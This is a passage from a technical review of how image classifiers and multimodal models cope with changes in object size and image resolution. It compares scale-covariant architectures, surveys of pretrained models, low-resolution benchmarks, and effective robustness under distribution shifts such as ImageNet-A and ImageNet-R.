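In the middle of the trained range, the standard network matches FovAvg. At 28 and 112 pixels, the edges of the range, it makes about twice as many errors as FovAvg, although both error rates are below 2%. Outside the range, its accuracy quickly drops below FovAvg's, in line with Azulay and Weiss's finding that augmentation helps mainly within the sizes it covers. Training on varied sizes barely improves FovAvg.

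The built-in designs also do better within the range of training sizes when training examples are scarce. Jansson and Lindeberg cut the number of training digits while keeping the full mix of sizes, and FovAvg held up best, followed by FovMax. An ordinary network has to learn each digit at each size, whereas a foveated network can apply what it learns from a digit at one size to the other sizes.

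Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Just a Matter of Scale?*, compared more designs on more varied pictures. Their benchmark, STIR, contains emojis, handwritten digits, traffic signs and aerial photographs, with objects at every width from 17 to 64 pixels in 64-pixel images. They trained nine small networks, one of them a standard convolutional network, on either all 48 sizes or a third of them.

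When the networks were trained on all the sizes, as ideal scale augmentation would allow, accuracy was generally high and no design was best on every dataset. Two networks with covariant kernels did best on traffic signs and worst on emojis. If training can cover every size that will occur in use, these results give no general reason to prefer a built-in design.

When the networks trained only on the middle third of the sizes, accuracy fell as the test size moved away from that range, usually faster for small objects. An ensemble and two new designs, PixelPool and SlicePool, were the most stable on digits. The ensemble is a scale-channel network that runs shared weights on copies of the image 64, 32 and 16 pixels wide and averages the results. PixelPool and SlicePool enlarge each kernel in steps of two pixels and select among the responses. Several earlier designs meant to handle size changes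 did about as well as the standard network.

Even the best of these networks lost accuracy over a range of less than fourfold, while the foveated networks had kept theirs over an eightfold range. The ensemble's channels differ by a factor of 2, which was too coarse a spacing for FovMax and may explain part of the difference. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that covariance may not be enough for scale generalisation, or that the networks are less covariant than their designers assumed. They measured the covariance error in four of the designs and found that those with smaller errors were more accurate. Among repeated trainings of the same design, however, covariance error and accuracy were not clearly related.

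Perzanowski and Lindeberg later tested their networks on the traffic signs and aerial photographs, and found that accuracy varied less with scale than it did for PixelPool and the two networks with covariant kernels. They did not match the number of weights across networks, which Altstidl and colleagues had tried to do, so part of the advantage may come from a larger or deeper network. None of their comparisons includes an ordinary network trained on rescaled pictures.

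The clearest advantage over augmentation comes from segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Scale Equivariant U-Net*, Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2022) modified the U-Net, a standard segmentation network, to make it approximately scale covariant. They trained it on pictures of pets and cells of roughly one size, then tested it over a wide range of sizes. It generalised far better than an ordinary U-Net, even one trained with strong random resizing. It is unknown how much of this advantage would carry over to classification, because a classifier can get the label right from part of an object, while segmentation also requires its outline.

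Covariant kernels can also help on photographs at their ordinary sizes. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) introduced one of the two covariant networks in the STIR comparison. Perzanowski and Lindeberg list its accuracy on the original STL-10 as 91.49%, against 88.52% for a wide ResNet with the same number of weights (11 million). STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, so this fits the pattern that built-in structure helps most when data are scarce.

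### The ends of the range, and the cost

A network with a finite set of scale channels loses its guarantee of scale invariance near the smallest and largest scales. When a picture changes size, some responses shift past the first or last channel, and the maximum over channels changes if one of those responses was the largest. Worrall and Welling tested untrained networks cut off at eight scales in *Deep Scale-spaces* (2019) and found that the covariance error rose steeply where a layer's kernels reached past the last scale. Designers can add extra channels beyond the range of sizes they expect, as Perzanowski and Lindeberg did at the small end.

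Image borders cause a similar problem. The foveated networks are invariant to enlargement about the centre of the picture, which suits a centred digit. An object 10 pixels from the centre moves to 40 pixels away when the image is enlarged four times, and may fall outside the window. Perzanowski and Lindeberg took the output at the central pixel for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the objects are centred, and the maximum over all positions for STL-10.

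No network design can recover detail that shrinking has removed, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy on half-size STL-10 pictures. Some of the drop may come from the mirrored borders that fill the frame around a shrunken picture. Jansson and Lindeberg also doubt that full invariance is practical over a hundredfold range of sizes, because an object a few pixels wide looks too different from the same object in close-up for one set of features to suit both.

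The evidence comes from easy classification tasks, with at most 36 classes and images no wider than 192 pixels. It therefore does not show whether sharing weights across scales would work well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Computation grows with the number of channels. In Altstidl and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, one pass through the training set took 1.3 seconds for the standard network, about 2.5 for the ensemble and 81 for PixelPool. Most of the designs took two or three times as long as the standard network. PixelPool might have been slower partly because Altstidl and colleagues had not optimised its code, whereas the other designs had fast code.

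Perzanowski and Lindeberg reduced the computation needed for training by starting with a single channel and copying its weights into all six for the remaining epochs. With the same total number of epochs, this also raised accuracy on small pictures in all three datasets. Running the finished network takes as much computation as before, since every picture still passes through all six channels.

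## Surveys of pretrained models

Researchers can download dozens of pretrained classifiers, test them all on shrunken images, and look for properties that the most robust ones share. Such a survey covers many more designs than an experiment that trains its own networks. It can show that two properties, such as accuracy and scale robustness, are correlated, but it can rarely show why, because the networks tend to differ in architecture, size, training data and training recipe all at once.

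### Characteristic scale in 20 classifiers

Kirupakaran tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet: five ResNets, five EfficientNets, three DenseNets, three ConvNeXts, two MobileNets and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). They have between 3.5 and 88.6 million weights. If A(s) is a network's top-1 accuracy when the image is s times its original size, the characteristic scale is

S_c = min { s : A(s)/A(1) ≥ τ },

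the smallest relative size at which the network keeps a share τ of its full-size accuracy. A smaller value means a more robust network.

The more accurate networks tolerated more shrinking. The correlation between full-size accuracy and characteristic scale was −0.890, with a 95% interval from −0.961 to −0.776, and the fitted line

S_c = 1.639 − 1.282·A(1)

explains 79% of the variation. By this line, a network with 70% accuracy starts to fail when a 224-pixel image shrinks below 166 pixels, and one with 80% accuracy holds out until 137. Removing any one network, or any whole family of networks, left the correlation between −0.915 and −0.845. Nor does the link come from dividing by A(1). For a given accuracy on small images, a higher A(1) lowers the ratio and so raises S_c, which would push the correlation the other way.

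Parameter count (the number of weights) predicts characteristic scale much less well, and its logarithm alone explains 37.3% of the variation. Adding it to a regression that already includes accuracy raises the explained share from 79.2% to 79.3%, and its coefficient is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.80). Adding architecture family raises the share to 85.9%, but adding that many terms would often raise it as much by chance (p = 0.55). Two of the seven families have a single member, so only a large difference between families would have been detectable.

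Kirupakaran also tested whether networks were more robust when their internal features changed less as the image shrank. The correlation was −0.003, but its interval runs from −0.528 to 0.480, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

### What the correlation can support

Kirupakaran omits two important details, the value of τ and the resizing method. Enlarging 32-pixel images to 224 pixels more than quadruples ResNet-50's accuracy on them, so different resizing methods could produce different rankings.

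Other studies allow a rough guess at the threshold τ. For a network with 76% accuracy, about that of a standard ResNet-50, the line gives a characteristic scale of 0.66, or 149 pixels. In Wang and colleagues' tests with direct resizing, a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels kept 87% of its accuracy at 128 pixels and 94% at 160. That puts τ at around 90%, or slightly higher if the images were enlarged again. If so, the characteristic scale marks where accuracy begins to fall and is little use for predicting accuracy at 32 pixels, where most of it has been lost.

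By the definition of characteristic scale, S_c, a network whose observed value is higher than predicted is less tolerant than expected, but Kirupakaran interprets it as more tolerant. Swin-T has the largest positive difference, 0.057, so on a 224-pixel scale it needs an image about 13 pixels wider than its accuracy predicts. EfficientNet-B1, MobileNetV3-Large, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 are also less tolerant than their accuracy predicts, while MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16 are more tolerant. The mistake does not affect the correlation with accuracy.

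The larger problem is that Kirupakaran did not control for training recipes. PyTorch's two sets of ResNet-50 weights differ by almost five points in accuracy, and Kirupakaran does not specify which set the survey used. Newer architectures such as ConvNeXt also come with recipes that use longer training and stronger augmentation. A recipe could raise both accuracy and robustness without either causing the other.

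Touvron and colleagues' training runs show that a less accurate network can be more robust. Their ResNet-50 trained at 128 pixels was 1.3 points less accurate on 224-pixel images than the one trained at 224 pixels, but 7.9 points more accurate on 128-pixel images. Kirupakaran accepts that the survey establishes an association but not a mechanism.

### LR0.FM and its metrics

Pathak and colleagues surveyed vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, on much smaller images. Their benchmark, LR0.FM, covers 66 versions of ten models and 15 datasets, including ImageNet, satellite pictures, textures and aircraft. The models classify without training on the labels. A text encoder turns phrases such as "a photo of a [label]" into one vector for each class, an image encoder turns the picture into another vector, and the model picks the class whose vector has the largest dot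 product with the picture's.

EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, one of the stronger small models, had an average accuracy of 69.6% on full-size images. Its accuracy fell to 68.8% when the images were shrunk to 128 pixels and enlarged again, 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. At 32 pixels it lost less than a quarter of its accuracy, while the ResNet-50 in Liu and colleagues' test lost about three quarters, although the two figures come from different datasets.

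Pathak and colleagues compare models by relative robustness, corrected for models near chance by the factor 1 − e^(−200E²). This correction cut ALBEF's score on aircraft from 37% to about 2%.

The correction works less well when there are few classes. A version of ALBEF trained on 14 million pairs scored 17.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures with ten types of land use, where guessing scores 10%. At 16 pixels it scored 17.3%. Its uncorrected robustness is 99%, and its corrected robustness is still 66%, although it is barely better than guessing. Pathak and colleagues chose the constant 200 as a compromise between 100 and 500, and a smaller constant would have lowered the corrected figure further.

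They also changed how the datasets are averaged. With a simple average, the ranking of the 66 models had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their ranking on ImageNet but only 0.26 with their ranking on EuroSAT. Their *weighted aggregated robustness* weights the datasets, using a computer search to find weights that make the overall ranking agree better with the unusual datasets. This raises the correlation with EuroSAT to 0.49 and lowers the correlation with ImageNet to 0.93.

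The drawback is that a few datasets dominate. EuroSAT, the aircraft set and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified) hold 62% of the total weight, while ImageNet holds 3%. EuroSAT has the largest weight, so the weakness of the correction on that dataset directly affects the final score. Pathak and colleagues recommend the weighted score for comparing models, not as a measure of true robustness.

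### Model size, data, fine-tuning and input size

Across the 66 models, larger ones were on average more robust. The cleanest comparison is among the versions of CLIP, because they all trained on the same 400 million pairs. The table gives their robustness (%) under the simple and weighted averages. The parameter counts include the text encoder.

| CLIP version | Parameters (millions) | 32 pixels, simple | 32 pixels, weighted | 16 pixels, simple | 16 pixels, weighted |
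|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 102 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 120 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-50x64 | 623 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 | 53.0 | 44.9 | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 | 63.4 | 51.4 | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 428 | 61.1 | 50.7 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

At 32 pixels, the simple average rises with size among CLIP's ResNets and among its transformers. Size is not the only factor, because a transformer with 150 million parameters beats a ResNet with 623 million. At 16 pixels, the trend reverses under the weighted average, with the smallest ResNet scoring highest among the ResNets and ViT-B/16 beating ViT-L/14. The effect of size within CLIP therefore depends on the metric for very small images.

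Pathak and colleagues also conclude that the quality of pretraining data matters more than its quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B were generally more robust than models trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, did worse than several models trained on far fewer. But Pathak and colleagues did not measure quality, so the term covers any difference between the datasets other than size. They list the lack of any analysis of the training sets as a limitation.

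They report that fine-tuned versions of ALBEF and BLIP were less robust than the originals on EuroSAT and on aircraft. The aircraft result depends on the metric. At 16 pixels, fine-tuning ALBEF on captioned photographs lowered its uncorrected robustness from 33.6% to 27.1%, but raised its corrected robustness from 4.2% to 11.0%, because full-size accuracy had risen from 3.6% to 6.1%. These accuracies are so low that neither comparison is very informative.

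Versions with a larger input size were also slightly less robust, as the last two rows of the table show. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the cause is the extra interpolation needed to stretch 16 pixels to 336. Part of the drop could have a simpler cause, since a model with a larger input usually starts from a higher accuracy. Its ratio can then fall even when it is as accurate on the small pictures as the smaller-input version.

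Small images changed the early layers of EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 more than the deep ones, as Liu and colleagues had found in convolutional networks. Using image-enhancement software to restore detail before classification lowered accuracy. At 16 pixels, the model's average accuracy was 25.0% with plain enlargement under that test's preprocessing, and between 8.8% and 20.9% with five enhancement methods.

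### Reconciling the surveys on model size

Pathak and colleagues find that larger models are more robust, and so does Kirupakaran. But Kirupakaran also adjusts for accuracy, which Pathak and colleagues do not, and finds that size then adds nothing to the prediction of robustness.

Adjusting for accuracy also changes what is being tested. If larger networks learn better features, and those features make them both more accurate and more robust, then comparing networks of equal accuracy would hide most of the benefit of size, even though size was the cause. A p-value of 0.80 from 20 networks is equally compatible with this explanation and with size having no effect.

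The two studies also cover different ranges of model size and resolution. Kirupakaran's largest network has fewer parameters than the smallest CLIP model. Kirupakaran's characteristic scale reflects mild shrinking, while Pathak and colleagues concentrate on images of 16 and 32 pixels.

Training experiments can answer this question better than surveys of pretrained models. Djolonga and colleagues trained their own networks, and their pasted-object tests support a real effect of scaling up. However, these tests concern object size and compare only two ResNets, so they do not establish that a larger network is more robust to lost detail.

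### Pretrained models and rendered objects

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered 3D models of objects from 54 classes against photographic backgrounds, changing one property at a time to isolate its effect. They further trained 11 pretrained models on objects shown mostly at one standard size, then tested them on new objects at other sizes.

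With only a final linear layer retrained, the models' average accuracy was 72.3% at the standard size and 22.7 points lower at varied sizes. With the whole network fine-tuned, it was 82.7% at the standard size and 20.2 points lower at varied sizes. Fine-tuning therefore slightly reduced the drop caused by changes in size, but it made the models a little more fragile on average across all the properties tested, which also included pose, background, position and lighting.

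The model MAE with a retrained final layer had the smallest drop, 6.8 points, but its accuracy at the standard size was only 21.1%. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose to 73.3% and its drop grew to 24.7 points, the largest of the 11. Low accuracy at the standard size makes the difference misleading here, as it did the ratio for ALBEF on aircraft.

Four of the architectures came in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet and one on a collection about ten times larger. After fine-tuning, the version with more data had a smaller size drop for three of the four. The exception was the vision transformer, whose drop grew from 17.0 to 18.0 points.

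Ibrahim and colleagues then varied the training images to test whether robustness to size transfers between objects. Even when half of the training images showed varied sizes, a large drop in accuracy remained. When only some classes varied in training, other classes benefited only if they closely resembled the varied ones. That result combines several properties, but it suggests that a network trained on dogs of every size would still perform poorly on small teapots.

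### Multimodal models

Before a multimodal language model receives a picture, software may shrink it, cut it into tiles, or convert it into a number of tokens that depends on its size. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,200 questions, with each picture resized to 12 lengths from 112 to 1,344 pixels on its longer side. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative.

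Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images at their native resolution, rose from 36.2% accuracy at 112 pixels to 59.9% at 1,344. LLaVA-OneVision, which splits images into tiles, rose from 42.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that native-resolution models reach higher peaks and tile-based models are more stable, though with only two models of one type and three of the other, the difference could come from something else. By their fitted lines, going from the smallest size to the largest adds about 2 points on questions about an image's general content but about 46 points on reading text.

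Their measure of instability adds up the absolute changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, so it counts a steady improvement as instability. MiniCPM-o 2.6 never lost accuracy as image size increased, so its total of 22.2 points equals its gain from the smallest size to the largest. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest total, 29.9 points, but its drops in accuracy add up to only 3.1 points.

Model rankings depend on the metric. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Qwen2-VL-2B is more stable than Qwen3-VL-8B by the *Res-Bench* measure, but less stable by the share of correct answers that stay correct after resizing. Models that tolerate enlargement do not necessarily tolerate added margins. Among ten models, Pixtral kept the most correct answers when pictures were enlarged, but the fewest when white margins extended them in one direction. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested models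 from four families on 49 kinds of image distortion. Resampling and geometric changes caused the largest drops, up to 34 points.

A one-pixel change in an image's size can alter a model's answer if it changes how the software divides the image. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width and that the software divided differently. They compared these with control pairs, also one pixel apart, that the software divided the same way. Averaged over seven models and four sets of questions, answers flipped between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often when the division changed.

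A one-pixel resize changes the pixels as well as the layout, so Lin and colleagues also held the image fixed and forced the model to use each layout in turn. In the four models they tested this way, changing the layout flipped more answers than changing the image, by 3.6 to 7.9 points, which is evidence that the layout change itself causes flips. In 178 of 300 errors caused by a layout switch, the model could still read out the correct text from the same visual input when told exactly what to read.

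In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested commercial services by printing random codes at various sizes on plain backgrounds and finding the smallest capital letter height that each model read correctly half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, this height was 4.2 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide, which the service shrinks before the model receives it.

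The shrinking rule is public, which allowed a direct test of whether shrinking explains the loss. The current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels along each side as an older one, so if shrinking is the cause, letters should have to be 1.74 times taller under the older limit. On the 8,000-pixel image, the measured ratios were 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5. On a 4,096-pixel image, both were about 1.55, less than predicted.

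Detail loss is only part of the problem, however. The service for Qwen3.8-27B passes on a 4,096-pixel image at essentially full size, yet the smallest readable letters were 9.0 pixels tall in that image, compared with 5.4 pixels in the 1,024-pixel image.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, sending each photograph either whole or as an overview plus up to nine tiles cut from the original. Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. When Claude's service had shrunk the whole photograph, the gain was about 17 points for both Claude models. When the photograph had arrived at full size, with no detail lost, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu attribute this remaining gain to apparent object size, since an object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

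## Tests under other distribution shifts

Most of the tests so far changed only the size or detail of an image. In practice, images also differ from training images in other ways. The object may lie at an odd angle, or the image may be a painting. Training on several sizes might help with these changes if it teaches a network to rely less on exact textures. If it teaches the network only to handle those sizes, it should not help with other changes.

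### Effective robustness

A network that does well on ordinary ImageNet photographs usually does well on unusual ones too, so a gain on unusual photographs does not by itself show robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings to separate the two. They define effective robustness as

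ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy of a typical model whose standard accuracy is x. To find β, they convert both accuracies to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a straight line through 78 models that had no special robustness training. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

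Suppose one network scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points to the shift, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

A method can also raise ρ by lowering ordinary accuracy more than shifted accuracy, which is no improvement. They therefore also require a method to raise accuracy on the shifted set. They call this gain "relative robustness" and measure it as the difference in accuracy between two models, but elsewhere in the literature on resizing the same term refers to a ratio.

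Five test sets come up repeatedly:

- *ImageNetV2* has 10,000 new photographs, which its makers collected by imitating the original ImageNet procedure.
- *ImageNet-A* has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- *ImageNet-R* shows 200 classes as paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- *ImageNet-C* applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths.
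- *ObjectNet* has 18,574 photographs that crowd workers took of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes, covering 113 ImageNet classes.

Researchers still use several of these sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) relies on the first three.

### Multi-resolution training on shifted images

Nunez and colleagues tested their ResNet-101s on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and three versions of ImageNetV2, which differ in how often human annotators agreed with the label. The network trained on batches of varying resolution was more accurate on every set than the one trained without them. It was also 0.35 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet, which may explain some of the gain on the other sets.

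On ImageNetV2, the fitted line has a slope close to 1 in log odds. According to Taori and colleagues' figures, a typical model with 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet scores about 79.7% on ImageNetV2, and the line from that point to the single-size ResNet-101 has a slope of 1.05. With a slope of 1, a gain of 0.35 points near 81% on ImageNet becomes about 0.5 points near 69% on ImageNetV2, because the same change in log odds is a larger change in accuracy there. The relationship is much steeper on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, for models more accurate than a ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet adds at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

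The 0.35-point estimate of the gap is uncertain. Over three training runs of each kind, the single-size networks averaged 81.03% (standard deviation 0.32 points) and the several-size networks averaged 81.79% (standard deviation 0.09 points), a gap of 0.76 points. The table gives the single-size network's accuracy (%), the gains in points, and the gain that ordinary accuracy predicts for the several-size network under each estimate of the gap.

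| Test set | Single size | Gain, several sizes | Gain, several sizes with curriculum | Predicted, 0.35-point gap | Predicted, 0.76-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 16.05 | 1.86 | 3.12 | at least 2.8 | at least 6.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.77 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2, matched frequency | 68.75 | 1.11 | 1.30 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| ImageNetV2, threshold | 76.82 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
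| ImageNetV2, top images | 81.30 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

On the matched-frequency set, the several-size network beats the prediction by 0.6 points if the gap is 0.35 and only matches it if the gap is 0.76. The smaller gap comes from the networks that Nunez and colleagues seem to have tested, but part of it may be luck with the validation images. A lead of 0.6 points is only 60 photographs out of 10,000. If exactly one of the two networks is right on a tenth of the photographs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Nunez and colleagues report no spread for any of the shift results.

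The 1.86-point gain on ImageNet-A is smaller than ordinary accuracy predicts, whichever gap in ordinary accuracy is used. The prediction is rough, since Taori and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the same 200 classes, and the gap on those classes may differ from the gap on all 1,000. The curriculum network gained more on ImageNet-A from a smaller rise in ordinary accuracy (0.22 points), which predicts a gain of at least 1.8 points. This is some sign of a benefit, but only one of two similar training schemes shows it.

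ImageNet-R provides the best evidence for a real effect, because both schemes beat the prediction by a clear margin. But the prediction assumes a slope of 1. A slope of about 3.3 would explain the whole gain if the ordinary gap is 0.35 points, and a slope of 1.5 would explain it if the gap is 0.76 points.

The shift tests also appear to use networks whose regularisation was not tuned. On ordinary ImageNet, single-size training caught up once Nunez and colleagues tuned dropout and stochastic depth, so a tuned single-size network might close part of the gap on shifted images as well.

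Nunez and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The networks trained on several sizes had a lower calibration error, though the paper shows the size of the difference only in a plot. Better calibration helps anyone who wants to discard doubtful predictions, but it does not mean the network recognises more images. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant changes its confidence but not its top label, so an engineer might get a similar improvement from a single-size network without retraining it.

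### Test resolution, data and model size

Djolonga and colleagues tried changing the resolution at test time, which takes less compute than retraining, on the same kinds of test set. They ran each model at eight sizes from 64 to 768 pixels and kept the best size for each. Following Touvron and colleagues, they also tried fine-tuning each model on training images prepared the same way as the test images.

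Testing at the best resolution gave clear gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet for most models, and fine-tuning often added more. On ObjectNet, fine-tuning with central crops could help even at the original resolution. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 improved only slightly. On ImageNet-C, the best resolution was often the training resolution, as expected, because the images are already cropped to 224 pixels. On the video test sets, larger inputs helped small networks but not large ones.

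These gains are upper limits in one respect, because Djolonga and colleagues picked the best resolution by its accuracy on the shifted set. As they point out, an engineer without labelled examples of the shift can't do that.

Taori and colleagues' list of models includes three networks both as originally trained and after Touvron and colleagues adapted them to larger test images, which allows a check on ImageNetV2 that controls for ordinary accuracy.

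| Network | Ordinary accuracy before (%) | Effective robustness before | Ordinary accuracy after (%) | Effective robustness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.04 | −0.02 | 79.00 | −0.67 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74 | 0.21 | 83.70 | 0.00 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures | 85.44 | 1.26 | 86.26 | 0.95 |

Effective robustness falls in all three cases. The adapted networks are still more accurate on ImageNetV2, by about 2 points for the ResNet-50, but the gain is slightly smaller than their ordinary accuracy predicts. Removing the train-test mismatch seems to help most on photographs that resemble ImageNet's validation set.

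Three antialiased versions of ResNet-50 also have negative effective robustness, between −0.12 and −0.53, compared with −0.77 for PyTorch's standard ResNet-50.

Djolonga and colleagues found that the amount of training data and the size of the network had much larger effects. They trained networks on subsets of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of errors that each change removed, and negative numbers mean the change added errors. The first two columns are for ResNet-101x3.

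| Test set | Ten times the training steps, same 1.28 million images | Ten times the steps and ten times the images | ResNet-101x3 in place of ResNet-50, with the most steps and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.3 | 31.6 | 24.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.2 | 38.7 | 28.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | −4.9 | 32.3 | 18.0 |
| ObjectNet | −3.7 | 25.4 | 16.4 |

Training longer on the same images left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, while training on more images raised it on all four sets. The larger network needed more images to improve much on the ResNet-50. With 1.28 million images and the longest training, it made at most 4.2% fewer errors on any of the four sets. The same changes had made the networks less sensitive to object size in the SI-Score tests.

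Higher ordinary accuracy probably explains most of this improvement, at least on ImageNetV2. Among Taori and colleagues' models with extra training data, the best was only 2.1 points above the line that predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy from ordinary accuracy, far less than a one-third reduction in errors. One ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line, as were five large networks trained on ImageNet-21K in much the same way as Djolonga and colleagues' models.

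Taori and colleagues concluded that extra data was the only broadly useful method and that its gains were small. CLIP, a later model with a far larger training set, showed much larger gains. Its ViT-L/14 version scores 75.03% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50, but 87.74% on ImageNet-R, where the ResNet-50 scores 35.39%. Pathak and colleagues' survey also found the larger versions of CLIP among the models that best tolerate 32-pixel images. Very large and varied training data may therefore produce robustness to both low resolution and other distribution shifts, without one kind of robustness leading to the other.

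### Reframing and ImageNet-A

Higher resolution improves accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which may be because their objects are smaller than ImageNet's. If so, these test sets partly measure robustness to scale.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested how far reframing alone can correct a classifier's errors. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. They cut nine 224-pixel crops from each resized picture, centred on the cells of a 3 by 3 grid, and padded with black where the picture was too small. This produced 324 versions of each picture, and they counted a picture as correct if the network got at least one version right.

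By this count, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rises from 75.75% to 96.78%, and even AlexNet reaches 90%. The count inflates any classifier's accuracy, because a program that guessed a different label on each of the 324 tries would score 32.4% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 100% on ImageNet-A's 200. Taesiri and colleagues therefore repeated the count with only the 36 most useful versions. The table gives the accuracies (%).

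| Classifier and framing | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard crop | 75.75 | 0.21 | 35.39 | 36.18 |
| ResNet-50, best of 36 versions | 94.46 | 55.68 | 61.42 | 69.60 |
| Random guessing, 36 tries | 3.60 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 31.85 |
| ViT-B/32, standard crop | 75.75 | 9.64 | 41.29 | 30.89 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, standard crop | 75.03 | 71.28 | 87.74 | 66.32 |

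The result for a single fixed framing is easier to interpret, since it involves no lucky tries. Enlarging every ImageNet-A picture and keeping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (The 0.21% in the table is the same network under the standard crop.)

Some of that rise comes from how ImageNet-A was built. It contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so a ResNet-50 starts near zero, and almost any change to the pictures would let it get some of them right. ViT-B/32 gives a rough estimate of this selection effect, because it matches ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet but was not used to select the pictures. It scores 9.64% on ImageNet-A, so about two thirds of the 14.58% could come from the selection effect and about 5 points from the larger object. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 score 2.69% and 1.37%, which suggests a smaller selection effect, but they are also less accurate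 in general.

The results by crop position also suggest that the objects are small and central. Taesiri and colleagues repeated the best-of-several count separately for each of the nine crop positions. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 reached 46.5% with central crops and between 21% and 28% with the others. The gap was similar on ObjectNet. On ImageNet, the off-centre crops were at most 2.3 points worse, which is consistent with objects filling much of the frame.

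Scale accounts for a small part of ImageNet-A's difficulty. After the best single zoom, a ResNet-50 still gets only about 15% of the images right. CLIP gets 71% right without zooming, and central zooming didn't improve its accuracy. Taesiri and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP uses the background.

Averaging predictions over zoomed-in versions of an image raised accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet but lowered it on ImageNet-R. Gains from multi-resolution training on the first two datasets could therefore come from training the network to handle smaller objects, so ImageNet-R is a cleaner test of robustness to other distribution shifts.

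Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images in existing benchmarks that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 zoomed and cropped versions. Leading classifiers that take 224-pixel inputs score below 19% on it. Like ImageNet-A, it is hard partly because its creators chose images that one particular model misclassified.

### Transfer between unlike changes

Researchers have studied transfer most closely with artificial corruptions, where they can measure how alike two changes are. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) applied each image change to many pictures and recorded the average shift in the features of a trained network's last hidden layer. They treated two changes as similar if these average shifts were similar, and measured the distance from a corruption to the nearest change that a training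 scheme can produce.

One study trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 schemes, every combination of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, networks whose augmentations had a smaller distance to the corruption tended to make fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Some augmentations unexpectedly resembled a corruption. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur than networks trained on colour changes.

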